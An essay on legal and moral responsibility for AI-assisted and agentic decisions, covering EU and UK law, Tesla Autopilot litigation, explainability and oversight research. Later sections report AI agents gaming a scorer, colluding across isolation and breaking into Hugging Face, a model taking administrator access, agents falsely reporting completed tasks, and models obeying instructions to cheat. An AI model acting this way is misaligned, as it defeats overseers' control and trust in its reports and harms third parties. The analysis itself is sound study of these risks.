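The Court of Justice of the EU showed how to divide control between two parties in *Fashion ID* (C-40/17), decided in July 2019 under the GDPR's predecessor. Fashion ID, a German online clothes shop, had put Facebook's "Like" button on its website. The button made every visitor's browser send Facebook the visitor's IP address and some technical details, even if the visitor had no Facebook account and never clicked the button. A consumer organisation sued the shop.

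The court considered each stage of the processing separately and held that the shop and Facebook jointly controlled the collection of the data and its transmission to Facebook, even though the shop never had access to the data. The shop had helped to determine the means by embedding the button, knowing what the button did. It also shared the purpose, because the button publicised its goods on Facebook and both companies gained commercially. But the shop was not a controller of anything Facebook did with the data afterwards, since it had no say in why or how Facebook did it. Its duties to inform visitors and, where necessary, get their consent covered only the stages it jointly controlled. The court added that joint controllers are not necessarily equally responsible.

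By the same reasoning, the lender and the vendor would probably be joint controllers when the lender sends the applicant's record to the vendor for scoring. If the vendor later uses that record to improve the score for other customers, it would be the only controller of that stage. Dividing responsibility by stage is sensible when each party dominates a different one. It is less useful for the refusal, where the vendor's penalty and the lender's cut-off both contributed to a single result.

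### When a lender becomes a provider

The EU's AI Act uses two other roles, provider and deployer. A provider develops a system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system. For high-risk systems, which include most credit scoring, the provider has the heavier duties, such as managing risks, testing the system and documenting it. The deployer must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and monitor how it works.

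Under Article 25, a deployer takes on the provider's duties in three situations:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market. A lender that sells the vendor's formula to smaller banks as its own score would be an example.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, for instance by retraining the score on new kinds of data. Moving the cut-off from 50 to 55 would probably not count if the vendor had left that setting to its customers.
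- It changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. A lender would do this by telling a general-purpose assistant to decide who gets a loan.

The third situation is the most important for agents because a goal-setter can become a provider without changing any code, as the lender does just by choosing the goal.

Article 25 transfers responsibility more than it shares it. The original company is no longer the provider of that system, though it must cooperate with the new provider and give it the information and technical access it needs. Even this duty does not apply if the original company clearly specified that nobody was to turn its system into a high-risk one. The new provider could then have to document a model whose maker has no duty to help.

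The Act originally applied these duties to credit scoring from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as 2 December 2027.

### The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce

In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published a legal statement on unintended harm caused by AI. The statement covers private law in England and Wales and does not bind the courts. Whittaker, who belonged to the expert group that supported the drafters, notes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that the statement leaves out data protection and public authorities' use of AI.

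Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that the Taskforce expects contracts to be the "primary basis" for allocating liability among the companies in a supply chain. Where there is no contract, most claims will be for negligence. According to Whittaker, a careless user and the developer of an application with a narrow purpose are both likely to be liable for foreseeable harm. The developer of a foundation model, a general-purpose model that other companies build on, is unlikely to be liable for uses that were unforeseeable or that others did not test enough.

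A&O Shearman's *AI liability* gives the Taskforce's example of a tool that reads medical scans. Its developer may owe patients a duty of care if it knew, or should have known, that the tool was likely to make harmful mistakes that radiologists would find hard to spot. A developer that issues updates to reduce risks may be more likely to owe this duty. This could discourage updates, although A&O Shearman expects developers to worry more about claims for leaving a known fault unfixed.

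Foundation model developers may also owe a duty when a foreseeable use causes foreseeable harm. In *You could be liable for not using AI*, Mandagere (2026) relates this to *Raine v OpenAI*, a pending Californian case. The claimants say ChatGPT encouraged a user's suicidal thoughts and told him about methods. OpenAI says it advised him more than a hundred times to contact crisis services. OpenAI provided ChatGPT to the user directly, so it cannot argue that another company chose the use.

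The Taskforce takes a firmer line on autonomous systems. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes it as saying that a "developer and/or deployer" is highly likely to be liable for what a system does autonomously, unless "acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". As with the driver who has epilepsy, the test is whether someone could foresee the kind of act, not the particular act. But "and/or" doesn't specify which of the two should pay, or how much. A developer or deployer is unlikely to be liable when a bad actor misuses the system, unless the system was obviously dangerous or the company could and should have prevented the misuse.

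The Taskforce also rules out vicarious liability for the AI itself because software is not a legal person. An employer can still be vicariously liable for an employee who uses AI carelessly. Non-delegable duties cover some of the remaining cases. If an NHS trust uses another company's diagnostic tool and a fault in it harms a patient, the trust cannot escape liability by blaming the developer. A&O Shearman notes that the trust could be liable even if it had taken all reasonable steps.

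If the developer is also liable to the patient, the trust could then claim a contribution from it under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978. Suppose the trust pays a patient £600,000 and the court puts the developer's share at 75%. The trust recovers £450,000 from the developer and bears the other £150,000. The patient has already been paid in full and doesn't need to take part in the contribution claim. In setting the shares, a court must give most weight to each party's responsibility for the damage and only limited weight to factors that did not help cause it, according to Litigation Letter's *Assessing contribution*.

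### *Benavides v. Tesla*

In August 2025, an American jury had to decide what percentage of the responsibility each party bore for a fatal car crash. On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla through Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo.

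The jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It valued the losses at $129 million, of which Tesla had to pay its percentage:

| | Full compensation | Tesla's 33% |
|---|---|---|
| For Benavides Leon's death | $59 million | $19.5 million |
| For Angulo's injuries | $70 million | $23.1 million |
| Total | $129 million | $42.6 million |

The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating a victim. Tesla therefore owed about $243 million, or 74% of all the money the jury awarded, although it bore only a third of the responsibility for the crash.

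McGee's share of the compensation was $86.4 million. He had settled with the victims before the trial, and Florida law generally makes each party pay only its own percentage, so the victims could not collect his share from Tesla.

The verdict shows that a jury can blame an inattentive driver without excusing the company that designed the system. It is less informative about how to calculate each party's share, because the jury did not have to explain why it chose 33% and not 20% or 50%. Each percentage point was worth $1.29 million in compensation.

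In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to set aside the verdict against Tesla, saying that the evidence "more than supported" it, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists Tesla's appeal to the Eleventh Circuit as pending. The Chamber, a business lobby, filed a brief on Tesla's side in July. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want the court to throw out the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, as Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports. Applying that limit to Tesla's $42.6 million share of the compensation would reduce the punitive damages to about $128 million and the total to about $170 million.

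### Small shares and one-sided contracts

Critics of shared responsibility worry that it gives each party too little incentive to prevent harm. Suppose again that the penalty on parental leave costs applicants €2 million a year, and that removing it would cost the vendor €900,000. If the vendor had to pay for all the harm, it would fix the formula. If the vendor, the lender and the company that supplied the records each owed a third, the vendor would save only €667,000 a year by fixing the formula, so it might put off the repair. All three would gain by paying €300,000 each for the repair, but they would have to discover the problem and agree on a solution, which gets harder with every company in the chain.

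Unequal shares can solve part of this problem. If a court made the vendor pay 60%, the vendor would owe €1.2 million a year and would have a reason to act alone. Basing shares on who could have prevented the harm most cheaply therefore gives better incentives than dividing them equally.

Contracts are a more serious problem. Nissenbaum warned in 1996 about "ownership without liability", the software industry's practice of selling products on terms that deny responsibility for them. Contracts between companies can have the same effect. A&O Shearman describes application developers as a "squeezed middle" because they are liable to their customers but may be unable to pass all of that liability on to the foundation model developer. Application developers are often the smaller, less expert firms that Reed and colleagues describe, so liability can end up with the company that has the least money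 and knows the least about the model.

A contract between two companies does not normally take away a victim's right to sue either of them, but it can determine who bears the loss afterwards. The 1978 Act lets companies exclude contribution claims against each other, so an NHS trust that accepted such a clause might have to pay a patient in full and recover nothing from the developer that made the mistake. The Taskforce concludes that victims have remedies without special AI legislation, according to Society for Computers and Law's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026). That conclusion is convincing for a patient who can sue a hospital, but less so for someone who can sue only a small, bankrupt software company.

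Joint and several liability is the usual answer to this problem. A victim can collect the full amount from any party liable for the harm, and that party must then recover the others' shares. The GDPR works this way for controllers and processors responsible for the same damage. If the applicant won €2,000 against a lender and a vendor who were equally responsible, the lender might have to pay all of it and then claim €1,000 from the vendor. If the vendor were bankrupt, the lender would bear that €1,000 loss instead of the applicant.

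This seems fairer because the lender, unlike the applicant, chose the vendor and could have checked its finances or asked it to carry insurance. The lender also has the contract and the records it needs to argue about each party's share. The rule also deals with much of Kiener's dilemma, at least where money is concerned. The applicant needs to sue only one party, and singling that party out is less unjust if it can make the others contribute.

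Sharing responsibility can still be harsh on a party that did very little. In *Walt Disney World v. Wood*, a woman was hurt at a Disney racetrack ride when her fiancé drove into the back of her car. The jury found her fiancé 85% at fault, the woman 14% and Disney 1%. In 1987 the Florida Supreme Court upheld a judgment that made Disney pay 86% of the damages, which covered the fiancé's share as well as its own. Florida's legislature later stopped courts from making one party pay another's share in most cases, which is why Tesla owed $42.6 million in compensation and not the full $129 million.

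There are compromises between the two positions. Some American states apply joint and several liability only to defendants above a certain percentage of fault. Another option is to divide an insolvent party's share among the others in proportion to their fault. If the vendor were 60% responsible, the lender 30% and the record supplier 10%, and the vendor went bankrupt, the lender would pay three-quarters of the damages and the supplier a quarter.

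These rules help only if at least one party is liable. English courts rarely award damages in negligence for purely financial loss, so in England the refused applicant would probably need a claim under data protection or equality law before anyone had to work out each party's share.

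## The view that explanations can close the gap

The loan officer signed the refusal without knowing why the applicant had scored 46. Some philosophers think this kind of ignorance creates the responsibility gap, and that giving the officer the reasons for the score before the refusal goes out would close it.

Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) set out this argument in detail in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. They want somebody to be blameworthy for a seriously wrong decision, not merely answerable for it. One reason is that people take more care when others can blame them. The other is justice, since a victim of discrimination, unlike a victim of a natural disaster, should have someone to resent.

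### Herbert and April

Suppose April, a Black woman, applies for a management job, and Herbert, a human resources manager, rejects her because of her race and gender. He is plainly to blame. But if hiring software rejects her automatically on the same basis, the developers, or the managers who bought the software, could be responsible only indirectly, for some earlier choice that led to the rejection.

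Baum and colleagues argue that indirect responsibility often fails, partly because of the problem of many hands. Careful testers may also miss a bias that appears only when unusual features combine. Even the least biased system anyone could build may treat a few people unfairly, though its makers did nothing wrong.

They conclude that the company should usually leave the decision to Herbert and use the software only to advise him. They make exceptions for trivial decisions, such as film recommendations, and for some that leave no time to hand over control, as in a self-driving car.

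Putting Herbert in the loop does not by itself make him responsible for discrimination. Suppose a trustworthy organisation has accredited the software, so Herbert reasonably believes it is unbiased and follows its advice. He knows he is rejecting April, but he has no way to know that he is discriminating against her, and his ignorance is not his fault. Under the knowledge condition, he is responsible for the rejection but not for the discrimination.

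If the software showed Herbert that it had marked April down for her race, he would know that following its advice meant discriminating against her. A less direct explanation might also be enough. If it listed her university, hobbies and postcode as the main factors, he might notice that the university is a historically Black one and check how the software had ranked similar candidates. Baum and colleagues admit that the less direct explanation works only if he already knows that software can discriminate through facts that look harmless.

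In a second version of the case, Herbert reads the ten best applications himself and puts April in his top three, but the software leaves her out of its own. Her excellent grades from Yale, useful foreign language and experience abroad are good but not conclusive reasons to choose her. The software may be biased, or it may have found that people with this combination of strengths soon leave for better jobs, so that facts which each favour April count against her together. Herbert cannot tell which is true, so either choice is arbitrary. He may wrong April by following the software or harm the company by ignoring it.

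Baum and colleagues argue that this creates a dilemma. When Herbert and the software agree, its advice makes no difference. When they disagree and his own reasons are inconclusive, he cannot make an informed choice, so he is not fully responsible for what he chooses. Without explanations, the software is useful only in the cases where it undermines his responsibility.

The first half of the dilemma is unconvincing, because a second opinion that agrees with the first can justify more confidence. Herbert also bears more responsibility than the second half implies. If he realises that he cannot tell who is right, he could interview April again or refuse to decide until somebody explains the ranking. The missing explanation may excuse him for discriminating, but it is a weaker excuse for taking a risk with her career.

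### Reasons and influential inputs

For the refused loan, feature attribution would show −15 points for months out of work and +1 for income. Baum and colleagues want a "reason explanation" that also states whether the system treated each fact as counting for or against the decision, how strongly the fact counted, and whether it cancelled, weakened or strengthened the force of other facts.

Suppose April's mother bribed Yale to admit her. The software treats the bribe as cancelling the advantage of a Yale degree and as a sign that April lacks integrity. Herbert, who is unscrupulous in this example, agrees that the degree no longer counts but thinks a rich, well-connected family would be an asset to the company. A list of influential inputs would show him only that the bribe mattered. A counterfactual explanation would show him that the software would have recommended April without the bribe.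 Neither would show him that he accepts one of the two roles the software gave the bribe and rejects the other.

A reason explanation must report what the system relied on, even if that was false or irrelevant. The human can then check whether the disagreement is about the facts or about what the facts support. In the loan case, the officer would learn that the formula counted 12 months as time out of work and treated such time as a sign of future default. An officer who knew that the applicant had been on parental leave could see from this what had gone wrong, but could not see it from the bare figure of −15.

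Baum and colleagues use a system's "reasons" to mean the information that plays a certain part in determining its output. They do not claim that software reasons as people do. For a neural network, they suggest building a simpler model that gives similar recommendations in similar cases, and taking the reasons from that model. The officer would then depend on the simpler model being accurate.

### What the applicant is owed

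In *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability* (2020), Mark Coeckelbergh treats responsibility as a relation between someone who acts and someone who is affected and may demand reasons. On this view, people who use AI must be able to explain their decisions to the people affected, and making the software transparent matters only so far as it helps them do so.

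On this account, an explanation that satisfies Herbert is not enough if he cannot pass it on to April. An engineer may need the formula's weights, but the applicant wants to know why the lender held a year of leave against them and whether it still thinks that was right. The second question is about the lender's judgement, so no technical method can answer it.

In *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* (2019), Scott Robbins objects to requiring AI to be explainable just because it is AI. He argues that whether a decision must be explained depends on its context and the harm it could do, whoever or whatever makes it. A refused loan calls for an explanation even if a committee refused it without a computer, while many uses of AI are too low-risk to need one. This seems right, and Baum and colleagues can accept it, since their argument concerns high-stakes decisions.

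The "catch" in Robbins's title is a more serious challenge. An explanation helps only if people already know which considerations are acceptable. If they do, Robbins argues, they could write those considerations into ordinary software and would not need machine learning.

But people can often recognise a bad reason without being able to list and weigh all the good ones. A lender can know that parental leave is not unemployment without knowing exactly how much a higher income should offset a larger debt. Robbins's point applies more strongly to the pattern in April's case. Herbert could learn from an explanation that the software predicts she will leave soon, but he would still have to decide whether it is fair to reject her for what similar people have done.

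### *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*

European data protection law gives some applicants a right to an explanation. The leading case is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), which the Court of Justice of the European Union decided in 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet, using an automated assessment, had found her not creditworthy enough.

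Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent her suggested that her credit was very good, which contradicted the refusal. The company claimed that trade secrecy protected everything else. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had breached the GDPR, but the Vienna authority in charge of enforcing the ruling decided that the company had already told her enough. CK challenged this in a second court. That court appointed an expert, who thought she should receive the formula, her value for each factor, and the ranges within which different data earned the same value.

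The EU court held that the GDPR gives people in CK's position a right to an explanation. The company must describe the procedure and principles it applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and can contest the decision. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The complexity of a company's system does not excuse it from this duty. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result.

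The vendor could therefore tell the loan applicant that being out of work for nine months instead of 12 would have raised the score to 50.5 and secured the loan. This explanation is true and easy to understand, but it sounds like advice to go back to work sooner. The applicant can't see the mistake from it unless the vendor adds that "out of work" includes parental leave. The duty to explain the principles actually applied should require the vendor to add this.

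The court also limited the use of trade secrets as a reason to withhold information. A company that considers the information secret must hand it to the data protection regulator or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, and the court held that the GDPR rules out such a blanket exclusion. The loan applicant might still never learn that the weight is 1.5, but the vendor would have to disclose it to the regulator or a court.

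### Article 86 of the AI Act

The right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* applies to decisions made by software alone, so it may not cover a refusal if a loan officer really reconsidered each file. Article 86 of the EU AI Act covers some of these cases. It applies to decisions that a deployer takes "on the basis of the output" of most kinds of high-risk system, including those used for credit scoring and hiring. A person can ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them and they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

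Article 86 puts the duty to explain on the goal-setter, whereas Dun & Bradstreet had calculated the score for another company. A lender that cannot see the vendor's formula would struggle to explain the main elements of a refusal, so it has a reason to demand the information before it buys. The article applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right to an explanation.

It is less clear when applicants can rely on Article 86. The Act's general start date is 2 August 2026, and the amended timetable, reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, makes no exception for Article 86. But in July 2026 the EU postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. The National Law Review reports that these rules now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit assessment and employment. Until then, a lender could argue that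 its score is not yet legally high-risk. The applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes credit scoring.

If a high-risk system was already on the market before the postponed date, the Act applies to the companies that make or use it only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A lender that keeps using an old, unchanged score could therefore argue that it never owes an explanation under Article 86. Systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030.

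Both rights help the applicant after the decision, but Herbert needs his explanation beforehand. The Act's rules on human oversight come closer to what he needs, because they require providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can interpret the output correctly. Those rules have also been postponed to December 2027.

### How much influence the human has

An explanation improves the officer's knowledge but may not give the officer any more control. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a way to measure a person's causal share in the results. They use entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, give the formula, which in simplified notation is:

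human share = H(Z | S) / H(Z)

Z is the outcome, and S is everything the system measured, inferred and recommended. H(Z) is the uncertainty about the outcome before anyone knows S, and H(Z | S) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The human's share is 0 if S always determines the outcome and 1 if S gives no information about it.

Suppose the software recommends refusing half of all applicants, and the officer reverses 1% of the recommended refusals and 1% of the recommended approvals, which nobody could predict from the software's data. Then H(Z) is 1 bit, H(Z | S) is about 0.08 bits, and the officer's share is 8%. If the officer reversed 5% of each, the share would be about 29%.

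Douer and Meyer applied the model to a weapon system that finds and classifies targets but needs some human involvement to attack them. They found that the human's share was often low even when the human had major functions. Their analysis was theoretical and assumed that the abilities of the person and the system are known and do not change.

*Theoretical, Measured, and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2021) tested the model in two laboratory experiments in which participants classified items with help from automated systems of differing quality. The model's predictions correlated strongly with the share of responsibility participants actually had and with how responsible they felt. The main exception was participants who were poor at the task but had a very good system. They relied on it too little, and so took a larger share than the model predicted.

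This is awkward for Baum and colleagues because the better a system is compared with its user, the less of its output a sensible user will change, so a human in the loop adds least where there is most reason to use the software. Explanations could raise or lower the share of decisions that users change. An officer who sees that the system counted leave as unemployment may overrule more refusals, while one who finds the system's reasons convincing may overrule fewer.

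An officer with a low share may still be responsible. One who reads every file carefully and always reaches the same conclusion as the software has a share of 0, yet acts for their own reasons, like Jones in Frankfurt's story. An officer who ignores the software and tosses a coin has a share of 1. The formula measures how much difference a person makes, which is evidence about control, but not how well they exercise that control.

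It also describes an average over many decisions, so it cannot show who caused a particular refusal. Douer and Meyer offer two other measures for single events. One compares the officer's final estimate of the risk with the estimate based on the system's information alone and the estimate based on the officer's own information alone. An officer who knew nothing except the score would get 0 on this measure.

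The other score measures how reasonable the officer's choice was, given what the officer knew. It equals 1 for the best available choice and falls exponentially as the expected benefit of the actual choice falls further short of the best one's. A one-unit shortfall gives a score of 0.37. But the score depends on the unit chosen. Halving the unit turns the same shortfall into two units and lowers the score to 0.14. A court would need a good reason for choosing one unit over another.

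### Instructions that the principal can justify

A loan officer sees each decision, but many AI agents act without anyone approving each step, so nobody is there to receive an explanation in time. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, September 2026) addresses this problem with the example of a research leader whose agent handles dozens of messages an hour. Approving each one would defeat the purpose of having an agent. Over a week, the agent declines meetings for reasons that each look sensible, but most of the refusals go to students who want supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice.

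Baum and colleagues propose that the principal, the person the agent acts for, should do much of the oversight before the agent starts. She writes a "normative agenda" that sets out the agent's purposes, what it may and may not do, what it must consider (such as her duty to students), and when it must hand a matter back to her. Afterwards she checks the agent's records against the agenda and revises it.

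In Herbert's case, the software had to give reasons to a human, whereas here the human must have reasons for her instructions and be able to give them to the people affected. The student can ask why the agenda did not protect time for supervision, even though the leader never saw the request.

The paper adopts Kiener's idea of strict answerability, so the leader owes an answer even for harm that nobody could have foreseen. The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that people are answerable only if they had an opportunity, in the situation itself, to respond to the reasons against what they did. Baum and colleagues reply that the leader could have responded to such reasons earlier, by taking precautions against that type of harm.

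If her agenda was reasonable and she checked the records properly, she owes an explanation but does not deserve blame. If she wrote it carelessly or never looked at the records, she may be to blame. If the agent's design prevented it from following a good agenda, the provider must answer for the failure.

Asking people to justify their instructions works better for open-ended instructions than asking who foresaw the particular harm. "Keep defaults under 4%" states only a purpose. A lender could add that parental leave does not count as unemployment, and that a person must review any refusal that depends on an employment gap. In Krook's pyramid scheme example, the user would find it hard to justify telling a system that could hire people and spend money only to "make me lots of money".

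In 2022, Baum and colleagues argued that April should be able to blame someone, and that an answer alone would not do her full justice. The 2026 proposal gives up that demand when a person is harmed despite a reasonable agenda, and offers only an answer. That seems fair to a careful principal, but it leaves the culpability gap open when nobody was at fault. The 2026 paper also leaves the question of compensation to others.

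Baum and colleagues acknowledge that agendas and inspections could become "oversight theatre", in which a company keeps the right documents without controlling anything. Inspection also depends on reliable records, and Baum and colleagues cite tests by Shapira and colleagues in which agents reported completing tasks that they had not completed. They argue that if the technology does not let principals set, inspect and revise an agenda properly, high-risk deployments should wait.

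This account of responsibility covers only a single human principal, leaving out institutions, groups of principals, and agents that negotiate with one another. It therefore does not settle who at the lender should write the agenda, or how much of it the vendor should write.

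## Can the party that sets the goal foresee the means?

People can set a sensible goal for an automated system only if they have some idea of how it might go wrong, and the main views about responsibility disagree over how much they can foresee. If a lender can tell from its own goal that a system may use harmful means, it meets the knowledge condition for responsibility. It usually has enough control too, since it could have worded the goal differently or not used the system, so much of the responsibility gap disappears. If the lender cannot foresee the harm, Matthias's argument applies, and holding the lender responsible requires strict liability or something like Porter's exception for people who delegate.

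### The exact act and the kind of harm

Whether the party that sets the goal could have foreseen the means depends on how precisely we describe them. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) describes a man who asked an AI agent to move him up a waitlist. The booking system had a flaw that let one user cancel another's reservation, and the agent used it to remove a stranger. The man could hardly have predicted this unless he knew about the flaw. But people move up a waitlist only when somebody ahead of them leaves or loses their place, so he could have foreseen that a persistent agent might make someone lose theirs.

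In negligence cases, courts usually ask only whether the defendant could have foreseen the kind of harm. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers in Edinburgh left an open manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. Two boys went to explore, a lamp fell into the hole, and an explosion badly burned the younger boy. The House of Lords decided in his favour because it was foreseeable that a lamp could burn a child, even though the explosion was not.

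The main reason for this rule is that people take precautions against kinds of harm. A watchman at the manhole would have protected the boy from a burn however it came about, so the workers did not need to imagine an explosion to know they should leave someone on guard. The details of every accident also differ, so if liability required foreseeing them, defendants would almost always escape it. The rule protects defendants too, because they are liable only for the kind of risk that made their conduct careless.

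It is not always obvious what counts as one kind of harm. In *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing* (1964), a cover fell into a vat of molten chemicals, which erupted and burned a worker. The Court of Appeal thought his employer could have foreseen a splash but not an eruption, and rejected his claim, although a splash would also have burned him.

A harm can be foreseeable without being likely. In 1951 the ship *Wagon Mound* spilled oil into Sydney Harbour, and the oil later caught fire. In the first case, the Privy Council accepted a finding that nobody could reasonably have known the oil would burn on water, and the wharf's owner lost. In a second case about the same fire, other claimants produced different evidence, and the judges held that the ship's engineer should have recognised a small risk. That risk was enough for liability because stopping the spill would have cost almost nothing.

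For the refused loan, "some applicant will suffer" is too broad a description, because every lender can foresee that. "The formula will take off 15 points for a year of parental leave" is too narrow. A reasonable description is that applicants will lose points for gaps in employment that are weak evidence of whether they will repay. Any lender that buys a score based partly on employment could foresee this. If an agent met the 4% target by falsifying the records of who had defaulted, that would be a different kind of harm, which the lender would need a separate reason to expect.

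### People who leave the means unstated

People sometimes leave the means unstated because they can guess them and would prefer not to say so. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested how people instruct a machine when cheating earns them more money. Each participant privately saw ten rolls of a die and earned one US cent for every point reported. Honest reports would earn 35 cents on average, and ten reported sixes would earn 60.

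In the first study, the researchers randomly divided 597 people into four groups. One group reported the rolls themselves. The other three had a machine report all ten rolls and instructed it in different ways:

- With explicit rules, participants told the machine which number to report for each of the six possible rolls.
- With training data, they chose one of three sets of examples, in which the reports were always accurate, sometimes too high, or always six. Each set showed ten rolls but only five reports, to imitate programmers who look at only part of their data.
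- With a bare goal, they set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", with five positions in between.

The second study had 801 participants, and people in the three machine groups could report the rolls themselves instead of delegating. About half delegated, regardless of how they had to instruct the machine, and the results for those groups cover only the people who did.

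| | Honest participants, both studies | 95% range, first study | 95% range, second study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | about 95% | 90–98% | 93–99% |
| Explicit rules | about 75% | 67–81% | 67–84% |
| Training data | about 50% | 43–60% | 37–58% |
| Bare goal | about 15% | 8–19% | 10–25% |

Köbis and colleagues predicted that people would cheat more when they did not have to spell out the lie, because vagueness lets them avoid seeing themselves as dishonest. They did not predict the fall in honesty from 95% to 75% under explicit rules, which suggests that delegating makes cheating easier even when the instruction is clear.

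The results weaken a goal-setter's defence that it had no idea how the system would meet the goal. A separate group looked at the three sets of examples, and their most common prediction of what a machine would learn from each set was correct. Participants who chose the set with only sixes could therefore probably foresee the false reports, though they never asked for one. Similarly, if a lender tells an agent to cut defaults and avoids asking how, that does not show the lender had no idea what the agent would do.

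The third study, which was closer to how people use AI agents now, asked 390 people to write instructions in ordinary language for a human and for a machine. The participants classified about 25% of their instructions as asking for some cheating, roughly the same share as under explicit rules and far less than with the dial. So the freedom to be vague did not by itself produce the 85% dishonesty seen with the bare goal. Other people who read the instructions put the figure at 40%, probably because some were hints. Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* (2025) reports that one participant told the machine to do what it thought was right, but added that "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad".

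In this study, people did not ask machines to cheat significantly more often than they asked humans to, but the machines obeyed more often. Across the die game and a second game about declaring taxable income, human agents carried out about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, although obeying earned them money. Four language models carried out about 60% in the tax game and 95% in the die game. These models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and current ones may behave differently. The most effective remedy was to add a sentence to the user's instructions forbidding the specific lie. A goal-setter who foresees a harmful means can therefore act against it with little effort.

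The experiments are better evidence about willingness to cheat than about foresight. The die game offers only one way to cheat, and everyone can see it, whereas a lender that asks for fewer defaults leaves open thousands of methods, most of which it has never considered. Participants stood to gain about 25 cents, had no identifiable victim, and did not risk a lawsuit. Some may also have taken "maximize profit" as permission from the researchers, although the result held when the dial was relabelled.

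Outside the laboratory, too, some products make the harmful means easy to guess. Köbis and colleagues mention rental-pricing software that its maker, RealPage, advertised as "driving every possible opportunity to increase price". The US Justice Department sued RealPage in 2024 over an alleged price-fixing scheme. A landlord who read that advertisement could not have known how the software set rents, but could have foreseen that tenants might pay more than in a fair market.

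### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had set the task and ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a collection of hacking exercises in which an agent must break into test software through one specified weakness and bring back data as proof. Under the instructions, an agent that used any other method would fail.

The evaluator METR sent two staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to OpenAI's offices for six days in total. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unusually persistent research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. For the test, OpenAI had switched off that model's filters against hacking.

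Many of the exercises were unintentionally impossible to solve. ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of the targets cannot be broken into through the specified weakness. Agents given impossible exercises looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined the attack.

METR concluded from the agents' messages and recorded reasoning that the attack was mainly meant to find out how the automatic scorer worked, so that the agents could trick it. Hugging Face's own investigation indicated that the intruders were looking for answers to the test, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). On both accounts, the attack served the goal OpenAI had set, a passing score. The agents assumed that the scorer would check how they had obtained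 the required data. OpenAI had never set up such a check, and the agents had already worked out how to produce the data, so the attack was unnecessary.

The agents' reasoning also showed that they recognised the attack was outside their task, so clearer wording from the goal-setter might not have been enough to prevent it. OpenAI had stated both the goal and a limit on the means, and the agents put great effort into getting round the limit.

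OpenAI set both the goal and the means, since it ran the test and trained the models. It could attribute the impossible exercises to ExploitGym, but it had no vendor to blame for the agents' behaviour. The case therefore depends much more on what OpenAI could have foreseen than on how to divide responsibility.

Few people would have predicted that hundreds of agents would organise themselves to attack Hugging Face. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls it "an absolutely wild incident". The title of the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* implies that such incidents were expected. Both reactions make sense, because someone can expect agents to break out of a test sooner or later and still be astonished by how they do it. If the harm is described more generally, as unauthorised access to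 somebody else's computers, a test of hacking skills with the filters off is an obvious place to expect it.

### Warnings before the attack

Several warnings came before the test began on 7 July:

- In May, METR published figures on how often AI agents cheat. At least 16% of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more involved cheating, according to a summary of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026).
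- Also from May, OpenAI's agents used improvised message boards during training, as the company later disclosed.
- On 26 June, one of OpenAI's models gained administrator access to the internal system through which the agents later exchanged messages.
- On 1 July, the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of 40 experts, released its first report. It said there were "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions", as Rudaw reported.

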